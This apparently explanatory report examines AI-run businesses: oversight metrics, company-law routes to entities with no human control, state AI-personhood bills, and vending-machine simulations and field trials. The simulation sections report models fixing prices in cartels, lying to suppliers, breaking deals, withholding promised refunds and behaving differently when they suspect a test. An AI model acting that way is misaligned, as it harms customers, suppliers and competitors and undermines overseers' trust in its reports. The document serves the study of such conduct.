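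An agent's own account isn't reliable evidence of its authority. In the same interview, Luna called itself the shop's "AI owner" and later said Andon Labs owned all of it. Luna also said a union would bargain with it, although Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. In its post, Luna accepts responsibility for any failure, but Andon Labs signed the lease, which costs $270,000 over three years.

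Founders' descriptions can also be too simple. Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, says that its businesses have no human "decision-makers". That is hard to reconcile with a Board that has to approve the shop's opening hours, though it may be a fair description of an ordinary day there.

### AI chief executives in title

Some companies have given an AI the title of chief executive but little apparent authority. In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese games company, announced that a program called Tang Yu would be the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. NetDragon said the program's role would include serving as a data hub and analytical tool to support decisions, which sounds more like advising than being in charge. The same year, the rum maker Dictador named a robot called Mika as its chief executive. Mika's work reportedly included finding possible clients and choosing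 artists to design bottles, while human executives made the major decisions.

Later appointments have been to boards. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi investment company IHC made an AI system a board observer, without a vote. In 2025 Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI board member with a vote. But one director can't pass a decision unless enough others agree, and directors don't usually run a company day to day.

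One could judge an AI executive's authority by whether it can spend money, hire and dismiss people, and act against the wishes of the humans around it. Luna seems to have had more power over spending and over hiring and dismissing people than Tang Yu or Mika, although it runs a single shop.

### Measuring human help

An intervention is a recorded occasion when a human changed, blocked, repaired or supplied something the AI needed. Counting interventions is the easiest way to measure oversight, but there are at least four others.

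| Measure | How to work it out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per month | Count every recorded occasion | A password reset counts as much as a new business plan |
| Hours of human help | Add up everyone's time, paid or unpaid | Blocking a ruinous order takes seconds |
| Share of decisions started by humans | Divide human-started decisions by all decisions | Thousands of trivial AI decisions make the share tiny |
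| Share reversed | Divide the AI decisions that people canceled or changed by all AI decisions | A low share can mean a good agent or an inattentive board |
| Survival without human input | Cut off the help for a set period | Existing stock and prepaid rent can carry a shop for weeks |

Weighting decisions by the money at stake makes the two shares more informative. But the share of decisions reversed still doesn't count proposals the agent never made because it expected the Board to reject them. An agent that has learned what its directors prefer could have no decisions reversed even though the directors still, in effect, set the strategy.

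The last measure is the most convincing because it shows what happens when the supervisor isn't there. The absence should be long enough for the agent to order new stock, sell it and pay the bills, which for a shop might take 90 days. Floor staff could still work under the agent's instructions. The owner would keep an emergency stop, but using it would end the test.

Surviving one such period is still fairly weak evidence. A shop with a one-in-five chance of failing each month would get through three months about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A more informative test would cut off help at several shops, or at one shop in randomly chosen months, and compare profits with and without help. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since a good decision by the Board in March may still be making money in April.

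### One month scored under two rules

An invented gift shop keeps a log of the help humans give its AI. During the month, the AI and its human helpers made 1,200 decisions in total, and the shop earned a profit of $2,600. The log leaves out the clerk's ordinary shifts.

| Day | Person | What happened | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Owner | Signed an insurance contract that the agent had chosen | 10 |
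| 6 | Engineer | Reconnected the card reader to the agent's sales records | 150 |
| 9 | Director | Canceled the agent's $14,000 order for candles | 5 |
| 13 | Director | Told the agent to sell gift boxes to local offices | 20 |
| 17 | Engineer | Added an instruction never to sell below cost | 45 |
| 22 | Owner | Proved her identity to the bank | 15 |
| 27 | Director | Approved the agent's holiday hours unchanged | 5 |

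Under the first rule, which measures human help, the AI passes if the month has no more than ten interventions and five hours of help, and if humans started or reversed fewer than 1% of the decisions. The shop had seven interventions, which took four hours and ten minutes. Humans started two decisions (the gift boxes and the pricing instruction) and reversed one. These three decisions were 0.25% of the total, so the AI passes.

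Under the second rule, which concerns judgment, people may sign, repair and carry things, but the shop has to be profitable without any business decision that a human supplied. The AI fails this rule. The gift boxes earned $3,100 after the cost of the goods, and without them the shop would have lost $500. The candle order was worse, because the shop had only $11,000 in the bank and paying for the order would have left the account $3,000 short.

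Weighting each decision by the money involved would have revealed part of the problem. If the agent tried to spend $40,000 during the month, the director reversed fewer than 0.1% of its decisions, but those decisions accounted for 35% of the money it tried to spend.

If the card reader had broken 11 times, the director had stayed silent, and the agent had made a profit from its own ideas, the shop would instead have failed the first rule and passed the second.

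For a test of whether AI can run a business, the second rule is better. A faulty card reader has nothing to do with the agent's ability to manage, and 25 minutes of a director's time can be worth more than the month's profit. But somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the help. Perhaps the agent would have thought of gift boxes a week later, or the candle supplier would have turned the order down. Researchers can rerun a simulated month without the director, but the judge of a real shop has to work from the log.

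### What the law requires of directors

The law limits how many people a test can remove. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be human. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. A UK company can have another company as an additional director, but not a computer program, because a program isn't a legal person.

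Neither rule requires the directors to set prices or choose suppliers, so they can leave operating decisions to software, much as they leave them to human managers. But UK directors also have a duty to exercise independent judgment, and one who promised to approve whatever the AI proposed could breach it. To operate lawfully, a UK company therefore needs a human director who keeps a real power to intervene.

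The Delaware requirement may be easier to avoid. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) notes that Delaware law puts a board in charge of a corporation unless its founding certificate provides otherwise. To test this, LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that it would have no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, would manage it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter, and LoPucki concluded that no human has to take part in managing a Delaware corporation. However, an official's acceptance of the filing supports that conclusion much less strongly than a court ruling upholding the arrangement would.

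### Companies with no members

A more radical proposal, from Florida State University law professor Shawn Bayern, would remove the owners as well. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common type of American business whose owners, called members, usually aren't personally responsible for its debts. An LLC's operating agreement, a contract that sets out how to run it, can differ greatly from the usual arrangements.

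Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that software could already do business on its own account using Bitcoin, and that an LLC with no members would give it a suitable legal form. The method has four steps, which Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
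3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue. The software still isn't one, but it has the practical use of those powers because it decides what the LLC does. Bayern calls this a "thin" kind of personhood and leaves aside constitutional rights such as free speech.

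The last step is the controversial one. Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, argues that a court wouldn't let an LLC carry on after its only member had left, because this would defeat the purpose of the statutes even if it fitted their wording. On his reading, an LLC can lack members only briefly. LoPucki also doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes.

Bayern replies that the founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would still have a member, so the rule about memberless companies wouldn't apply. LoPucki thinks this version probably works in nearly every state.

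Another version keeps human members but makes it almost impossible for them to act. On the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can't do anything unless all of them agree. A test that only counts humans would classify the second company as heavily supervised.

If one state allowed software-controlled LLCs, they could probably operate in the other states too. Under the "internal affairs" doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal management, even when it does business elsewhere.

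Regulators could still fine the company, and a state could go to court to dissolve it. The company would also have to know when to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer in advance, with authority only to respond to lawsuits, which would bring back a narrow human role.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki accepts much of Bayern's legal argument and finds the result alarming. He defines an "algorithmic entity" as a legal entity that software controls without human participation. This is stricter than most tests of AI-run businesses. A human may have written the software, but must no longer be able to change it. Andon Market wouldn't qualify, because Andon Labs owns the shop and maintains the system that runs it.

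Bayern argues that removing the last human changes little, since software can already do almost anything in business with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that a collaborator may fear prison or shame in front of friends, and that nearly any human would refuse to go beyond some point. Software without a human controller has none of these limits. It could also copy itself into new companies, so the rest would continue if a court closed one. In 2018, forming a company took as little as an hour in some places and cost as little as $70 in others.

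LoPucki expected such entities to do best in crime, where it is most useful that they can't be imprisoned. He also doubted that governments could find them, because most American states didn't ask who owned or controlled a new company. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required many companies to report their owners, but the problem remains because in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

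His argument implies that a company with no members would be the cleanest test of AI without human oversight, because no owner or director could secretly make the decisions. But there would also be no owner or director to stop the AI if it began defrauding customers or fixing prices with a rival.

A newer proposal, Arbel (2026), tries to avoid this with a type of company called an "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Every action by an AI in the company could then be traced to a human owner. The A-corp would also own the computing power and other resources that its AIs need to reach their goals, so a fine would threaten those resources. That threat could deter the AIs only if they had stable goals. Arbel expects that AIs in control of an A-corp would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, which would make the company's behavior more consistent over time.

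### State laws on AI personhood

State politicians have mostly moved in the opposite direction from Bayern. By mid-2026, legislatures in at least nine states had passed or considered laws against recognizing AI as a legal person, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Several later bills copied Utah's definitions, and Washington's bill would deny legal status to AI as well as to the weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

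Tennessee enacted its law in April 2026, after a House vote of 93 to 2, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The law excludes AI from the state's definitions of "person", "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to the law firm Orrick. In the Tennessee House Republicans' press release *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors referred to companies that had appointed robots as chief executives but didn't name any.

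Liability was a common reason for these bills. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, worried that a company could blame a self-driving car's software for a crash, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). The sponsor of Ohio's bill wanted courts to be clear that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", News From The States reported.

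Most of these laws and bills would have little direct effect on a shop like Andon Market, because a human-owned company is already the legal person. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. It would bar an AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in a "similar role", and would void any such appointment. It would also bar an AI from owning property. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* had much the same provisions.

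Under Ohio's bill, Luna couldn't be Andon Market's chief executive. It's less clear whether Andon Labs could keep following Luna's decisions without giving it a title, because a court would have to decide whether choosing stock and staff amounts to a "similar role".

The bill's supervision rules could be a bigger obstacle. Owners would have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and inadequate supervision could count as negligence. An AI that hires and dismisses people probably affects their welfare, so an owner who cut off all human input for 90 days would be taking a legal risk.

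The bill might not stop Bayern's memberless LLC, though, because it defines an AI's "owner" to include any legally recognized entity that operates the AI. An LLC with no members could therefore claim to be the responsible owner of the software that controls it. A court might well reject this as absurd, or decide that the software was serving as a manager. But a bill meant to ensure that a human is always responsible should require that more directly.

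No bill with rules like these had become law by mid-2026. Ohio's was still in committee in April, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. Missouri's died when the legislature adjourned in May, according to Ungovr, an unofficial tracker. Oklahoma's narrower bill passed the House 94 to 2 but didn't become law. Maynard said in High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that he would consider bringing back some of his ideas.

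The laws that have passed may not be permanent either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was pending in June. The Regulatory Review criticizes all of the laws and bills for having no expiry date, and suggests that Oklahoma could have required its legislators to vote again after ten years.

### Which roles a lawful test has to keep

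The law doesn't generally require an AI-run business to have engineers, physical workers or an editor. A business that sells software online may need no physical workers, and a publisher can print articles no editor has approved if it accepts the legal consequences. A test can therefore exclude these three roles if the AI is good enough to do without them.

Owners are harder to remove. One company can own another, but in an ordinary business the chain ends with people. The only way around this is a structure like Bayern's, and a test that used one would also be a test of American company law. A UK company must have a human director, and so must a Delaware corporation with an ordinary board. An American LLC doesn't need a board, so a test there could do without directors, but its human owners could still step in. The contracts also have to bind some legal person, and in practice a human will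 usually have to deal with the bank and sign the lease.

A lawful test can still limit what these people do. The owner can set the budget and the forbidden activities before the test starts, then leave the agent alone. The signatory can sign every legal agreement the agent negotiates. Directors need to keep the power to stop the business because they may have a legal duty to use it. The rules can treat a stop as the end of the test. The log should record every other decision these people make and how much money was at stake.

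## Simulated businesses

In a simulation, nobody has to sign a lease or reconnect a card reader, so researchers can let an AI agent run a business without any human help and repeat the test many times. The best-known simulations are Andon Labs' vending machine tests, where the top score roughly tripled in a year. Several of the models that did well lied to suppliers or fixed prices with competitors.

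### How the early agents collapsed

In the original Vending-Bench, published in February 2025, software simulates everyone the agent deals with. When the agent emails a wholesaler, the language model GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about the real wholesaler from a web search. GPT-4o also sets a reference price for each product, the expected sales at that price, and how sharply sales fall when the price rises, all of which are hidden from the agent. The simulator then adjusts each day's sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

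Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times from a starting balance of $500 and ranked the models by average net worth. These are some of the results:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one five-hour run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
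| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The human did better than the worst run of every model, but played only once, so it is unclear how badly they might do in other attempts. When asked afterwards, they said they thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely no matter how many times they played.

Most of the models' failures began when the agent assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and that morning the agent told its helper to restock the machine, though the goods weren't due until later in the day. The helper reported that there was nothing to stock. Instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have, the agent treated the missing goods as a crisis.

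In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided after a couple of weeks that the business had failed and closed it. It then noticed that the $2 daily fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him shorter and shorter deadlines, ending with one second to pay $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after it started narrating its own despair as a story, in which the main character noticed the date on an old email. The model then restocked the machine and made some sales.

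None of these agents faced a difficult problem. They could write a good email to a supplier and choose a sensible price, but they lost track of the situation after even a minor setback. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales after an average of 102 days.

Backlund and Petersson also changed the simulation's settings one at a time, using GPT-4o mini. When they raised the daily fee to $5, every run ended within 100 days. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, because an agent with no bills to pay tended to keep waiting for the next day. Agents with a larger memory did worse than those with a smaller one. That model is long out of date, so the experiments are mainly useful for showing what kinds of failure to look for.

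### A year with dishonest suppliers

Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in late 2025, lasts a simulated year and makes the agent's trading partners much less reliable than in the first version. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then substitute a worse one. Even honest suppliers charge as much as they can, so the agent has to haggle. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version.

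The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock no longer counts, so money spent on it lowers the score.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and that the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6, which left little room for profit.

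The best average score has risen quickly. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn $63,000. The last column compares the best average score with that figure.

| When | Leading model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
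| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

The November figure comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the leaderboard.

Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 (about $206 a day for 302 days) knowing how its own simulator works, and no agent has achieved that score. The figure still suggests that the best agents miss most of the available money. Andon Labs also fitted a straight line to the record scores, and the line rises by $822 a month. If that trend continued, an agent would reach $63,000 around mid-2031, but the records cover such a short period that this projection could easily be wrong.

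All four leaders multiplied their money more than tenfold, which is the return Suleyman asked for, but a vending machine needs very little capital. Gemini 4 Carbon made a profit of almost $16,000, which would be a return of only about 16% on Suleyman's $100,000. To pass his test, an agent would have to find many more customers, and a simulation of one machine doesn't measure whether it can.

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices, either by haggling or by switching suppliers. They therefore seem to have overcome the breakdowns that ruined many runs in early 2025. They now differ mostly in how well they buy.

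Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged $11,182. Small gaps in the ranking mean little because each average comes from only five or six runs. For example, Opus 5 led Opus 4.7 by $245, but the reported margin of error for Opus 5's score was more than $2,000 either way.

Running the model for a simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Astra finished with $1,087 more than Sol but cost $706 more to run, so an owner would have gained less than $400 by choosing Astra.

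### AutoVend and the rule-based manager

AutoVend (October 2026) gives an agent 40,000 yuan, or roughly $6,000, to run 20 vending machines for 180 days. The machines stand in factories, campuses, apartment blocks, shopping areas and offices, and share one warehouse. The agent chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach the warehouse, and sending a worker to a machine costs 35 yuan, however many items the worker loads. Goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and each expired item sold brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.

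Shi and colleagues based the customers on six months of records from 99 real machines, which sold 220,128 items. The simulator works out how attractive each product is on a given day roughly like this:

attraction = popularity × √(share of the machine that is full) × min(1, units on display ÷ 5) × (price ÷ usual price)^−ε × weather and holiday effects

ε measures how sensitive customers are to price and ranges from 2.4 to 3.5 depending on the site. If ε is 3, raising a product's price by 10% makes it 25% less attractive. Letting the machine become half empty makes everything in it 29% less attractive. The simulator then compares the products' total attractiveness with the option of buying nothing and draws a random number of purchases.

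The agent sees its sales but not how much it would have sold with fuller machines. If it leaves them half empty, sales will be weak, and it could easily conclude that customers don't want much and order even less.

To check the model of demand, Shi and colleagues fitted it to earlier records and tried to reproduce eight weeks of sales at 67 machines. The simulated total was within 0.7% of actual sales. The weekly errors for individual machines added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% when assuming that the previous four weeks would repeat. AutoVend is a better test of stocking than of pricing, because Shi and colleagues chose the price sensitivities themselves and didn't test them against real data.

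The agents competed with a conventional program. For each product, it applies the "newsvendor" rule, a standard formula for deciding how much to stock:

chance of meeting all demand = profit lost on a missed sale ÷ (that profit + cost of an unsold unit)

If a missed sale loses 2 yuan of profit and an unsold unit costs 0.2 yuan in storage and spoilage, the target is 2 ÷ (2 + 0.2), or 91%. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks each machine weekly, and tests price changes to see which raise gross profit. It uses only information the agents could also see.

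| Manager | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Share of stock wasted | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 0.60% | 3,950 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | — | 0.17% | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 0.27% | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 1.85% | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 0.16% | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 0.60% | 517 |

GPT-6.1 Sol produced all three runs that beat the program. An owner would have lost money by replacing the program with any of the other four models. But Shi and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. They also ran every agent in a single simulated world, so the ranking might have been different with other customers.

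Many of the mistakes were basic. In one run, Kimi K3 sent out 49 deliveries after reading that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total, but all 49 failed because the particular products weren't in stock. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to send a worker to a campus machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit, and the worker added four items. A few lines of ordinary code could have blocked both decisions, so a better scaffold might have raised these scores considerably.

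Even GPT-6.1 Sol wasn't good at deciding which product range to put at which site. Moving its existing ranges between sites would have improved its results more than the same change would have improved the rule-based program's.

### Simulations of larger businesses

Researchers published several other business simulations in 2026. RetailBench simulates a supermarket, and MerchantBench simulates an online store where feedback arrives at different speeds. E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four online stores that share a warehouse and receive payments late. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, AutoVend gives one agent the most sites to run, but the business is a chain of vending machines, and the agent has no employees to manage or new markets to enter.

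A 2024 management simulation at the University of Cambridge was closer to a chief executive's job. The AI model reportedly beat human players on most measures, but a virtual board dismissed it sooner.

Those results are compatible, because a manager can do very well on average and still have an occasional disastrous quarter. If a board dismisses managers after their first disastrous quarter, a manager with a 10% chance of one each quarter will last ten quarters on average, and a manager with a 5% chance will last 20, even if the first earns twice as much in normal quarters. Vending-Bench's headline averages would not show this difference, so the worst run is worth reporting too.

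### Cartels in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other and trade, but each is scored separately. Agents might earn more by agreeing to raise prices, but one could then earn even more by undercutting the others. Suppose two agents each sell 20 bottles of water a day at $2, and each bottle costs them $1, so each makes $20 a day. If both raise the price to $3 and sales fall to 15 bottles each, each makes $30. But if one then drops its price to $2.80 and sells 25 bottles, it makes $45 while the other makes very little.

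Price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal in the United States, but Claude Opus 4.6 organized one in the simulation. It persuaded all three of its competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to the website Claude World, although TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions a deal with only one competitor. "My pricing coordination worked!" the model wrote. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

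Opus 4.8, from May 2026, joined cartels less often than earlier Claude models, but Fable 5, from the following month, reversed that improvement. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

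In the summer, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a simulated vending business. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which cites TechCrunch. After breaking a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 waited a week to tell it, and during that week Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi K3's prices.

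Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about 30 times and decided against it every time, but it did lie to suppliers.

### Lies to suppliers and unpaid refunds

An agent may misremember a price, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the agent could see at the time, or if the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

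Opus 5.5 clearly met this standard. In one run, it reduced each price it had paid by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

Earlier, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer, buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it was also ordering from their competitors. Claude World reports that the lie got it a 40% discount.

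The models also treated customers badly. When a buyer complained about an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 promised a refund but didn't pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Opus 5 made no such false promises but ignored complaints that deserved a refund. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. It also wrote in its notes a policy of not telling suppliers when they sent the same shipment twice.

The table combines what Andon Labs and the press reported about each model's conduct. A dash means that the reports don't cover the matter.

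| Model | Average alone | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Organized a cartel | Yes | Promised one, didn't pay |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Proposed none | None found | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below GPT-5.5 | Less than before | None found | — |
| Claude Fable 5 | — | Proposed it | Yes | — |
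| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six games | Yes | Ignored complaints |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | None found | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused | Yes | Refused |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Yes | — |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Yes | Refused most |

Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra made the most money of these models without lying. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena, although Opus 4.7 made more when each ran alone. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) describes GPT-5.5's tactics as clean, but that description comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was citing Andon Labs' results and had an obvious interest in them.

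Lying may still have helped. Comparing different models doesn't separate the effect of honesty from that of skill, and within a single run the lies did get lower prices. The subtitle of Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", suggests a trade-off. But according to a post collected by Backlist, Anthropic's technical report on Opus 4.8 partly attributed the low score to how easily other agents took advantage of the model. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that an agent can be honest without being gullible. The best way to measure what dishonesty is worth would be to run one model many times with and without a rule against lying, and compare the balances.

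### Whether the instructions are to blame

A common objection is that the models were only following orders, because the prompt told them to do "whatever it takes" to make money. The instructions are certainly one-sided, and a person under that kind of pressure might cheat too. Under the Vending-Bench 2 prompt, only the agent's balance after a year counts. In the Arena games with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, the prompt also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to notes on the model's system card titled *Andon Labs*.

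The instructions can't fully explain the behavior, though. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the same Arena games, and only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Human managers are also told to maximize profits, and most understand that this doesn't include crime. If an owner has to list every illegal act in advance, the agent needs far more supervision than an ordinary manager.

But the instructions probably do affect how often agents misbehave, and a business owner can write better ones. A low rate of cheating under a prompt that invites it would be strong evidence of good conduct, but a model that cheats often under that prompt might behave differently if it were also told to obey the law. Opus 4.6's cartel therefore shows that it was willing to fix prices under pressure, but not how often it would do so in a shop with sensible rules.

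### Agents that know they are in a test

A second difficulty is that the models often realize the business is simulated. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and remembered the research paper, including each product's hidden price sensitivity, reference price and base sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customers' complaints as tests, 新智元 reported.

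It was partly right, because the simulator does contain dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But its knowledge didn't help it much. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, negotiated poorly, and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution only partly explains the low score.

The ethical results are hard to interpret when a model knows it is being tested. It might lie because it knows that no real supplier can be harmed, just as a decent person might rob a bank in a video game. It might also behave well because it suspects that somebody is grading it. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes that model as "scared of getting caught", so its good record in the simulation might not last in a business where nobody checked.

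In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson cited the same problem as a reason to test agents with real customers. TechFeed reported that he also doubts cheating in simulations is harmless, because nobody has shown that models can tell a test from reality as reliably as people can tell a game from real life. An agent that mistakes real customers for simulated ones could do serious damage.

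Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Five days later Andon Labs published the Arena results, which included the cartels and broken agreements. Both reports could be accurate, since Anthropic's audit and a year of competing for money put a model in very different situations. The competition is more relevant to someone who wants an AI to run a business.

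### What carries over to real businesses

Simulations are best at comparing agents. Shi and colleagues gave five models and a conventional program the same customers, costs and starting cash, which would be impossible with real shops. A simulated year costs a few hundred dollars, so researchers can repeat it to measure how often an agent fails. Evidence about whether agents stay coherent over long periods probably applies fairly well to real businesses, because tracking orders and cash over thousands of steps is much the same task whether or not the customers exist. An agent that becomes incoherent after a late delivery in a simulation therefore shouldn't run a real shop.

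Success in a simulation is weaker evidence than failure, partly because a formula generates the demand. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o set how customers react to prices. AutoVend's customers are more realistic, but they still don't read reviews, tell their friends about a rude reply, or stop drinking soda because of a news story. A model with information about the formula can also exploit it, an advantage real shopkeepers don't have.

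The simulations also leave out most legal consequences. AutoVend fines agents for selling expired food, but Andon Labs' description of Vending-Bench 2 includes no courts or regulators, so an agent can keep everything it earns by joining a cartel or lying. A $20,000 lawsuit would bankrupt every agent on the leaderboard. Their final balances may therefore overstate what the same conduct would earn in a real business.

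Simulated agents also have little opportunity to create anything new. An AutoVend agent picks from a fixed catalog, and if a Vending-Bench agent thought of a new kind of snack, its sales would depend on GPT-4o's estimate of who might buy it. In Make Me a Million-Bench, agents had to find real customers for their own ideas, and Andon Labs recorded only 12 sales across all 15 businesses. The test lasted three days, which is too short to judge a business, but agents running a simulated vending machine never have to find a first customer.

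## Real shops and a café run by AI

Since 2025, AI agents have managed vending machines in several offices, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. These field trials involved real customers, suppliers and money. The machines in Anthropic's offices went from losing money to making a profit in most weeks. The gift shop and the café have lost money since they opened. Andon Labs helped run all of these trials, so most of the evidence comes from one small company, its partner Anthropic, and the journalists who visited.

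| Trial | AI model | Starting money | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (spring 2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | — | Restocking and supplying goods | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase (to December 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | — | Restocking, a check on every purchase, occasional rescues | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom (late 2025) | Claude | — | — | Bankrupt |
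| Andon Market (since April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Shop staff, personnel matters, the Board | $60,000 left in September |
| Stockholm café (since April 2026) | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | 300,000 kronor | Baristas, technical support | Still unprofitable in November |

A dash means that the published accounts don't give the detail.

### Project Vend's first phase

The first shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder, and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. It could also search the web and email people for help with physical work.

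The customers and their payments were real, but the supply chain was partly staged, so the trial was a better test of selling than of buying. Claudius's emails went only to Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.
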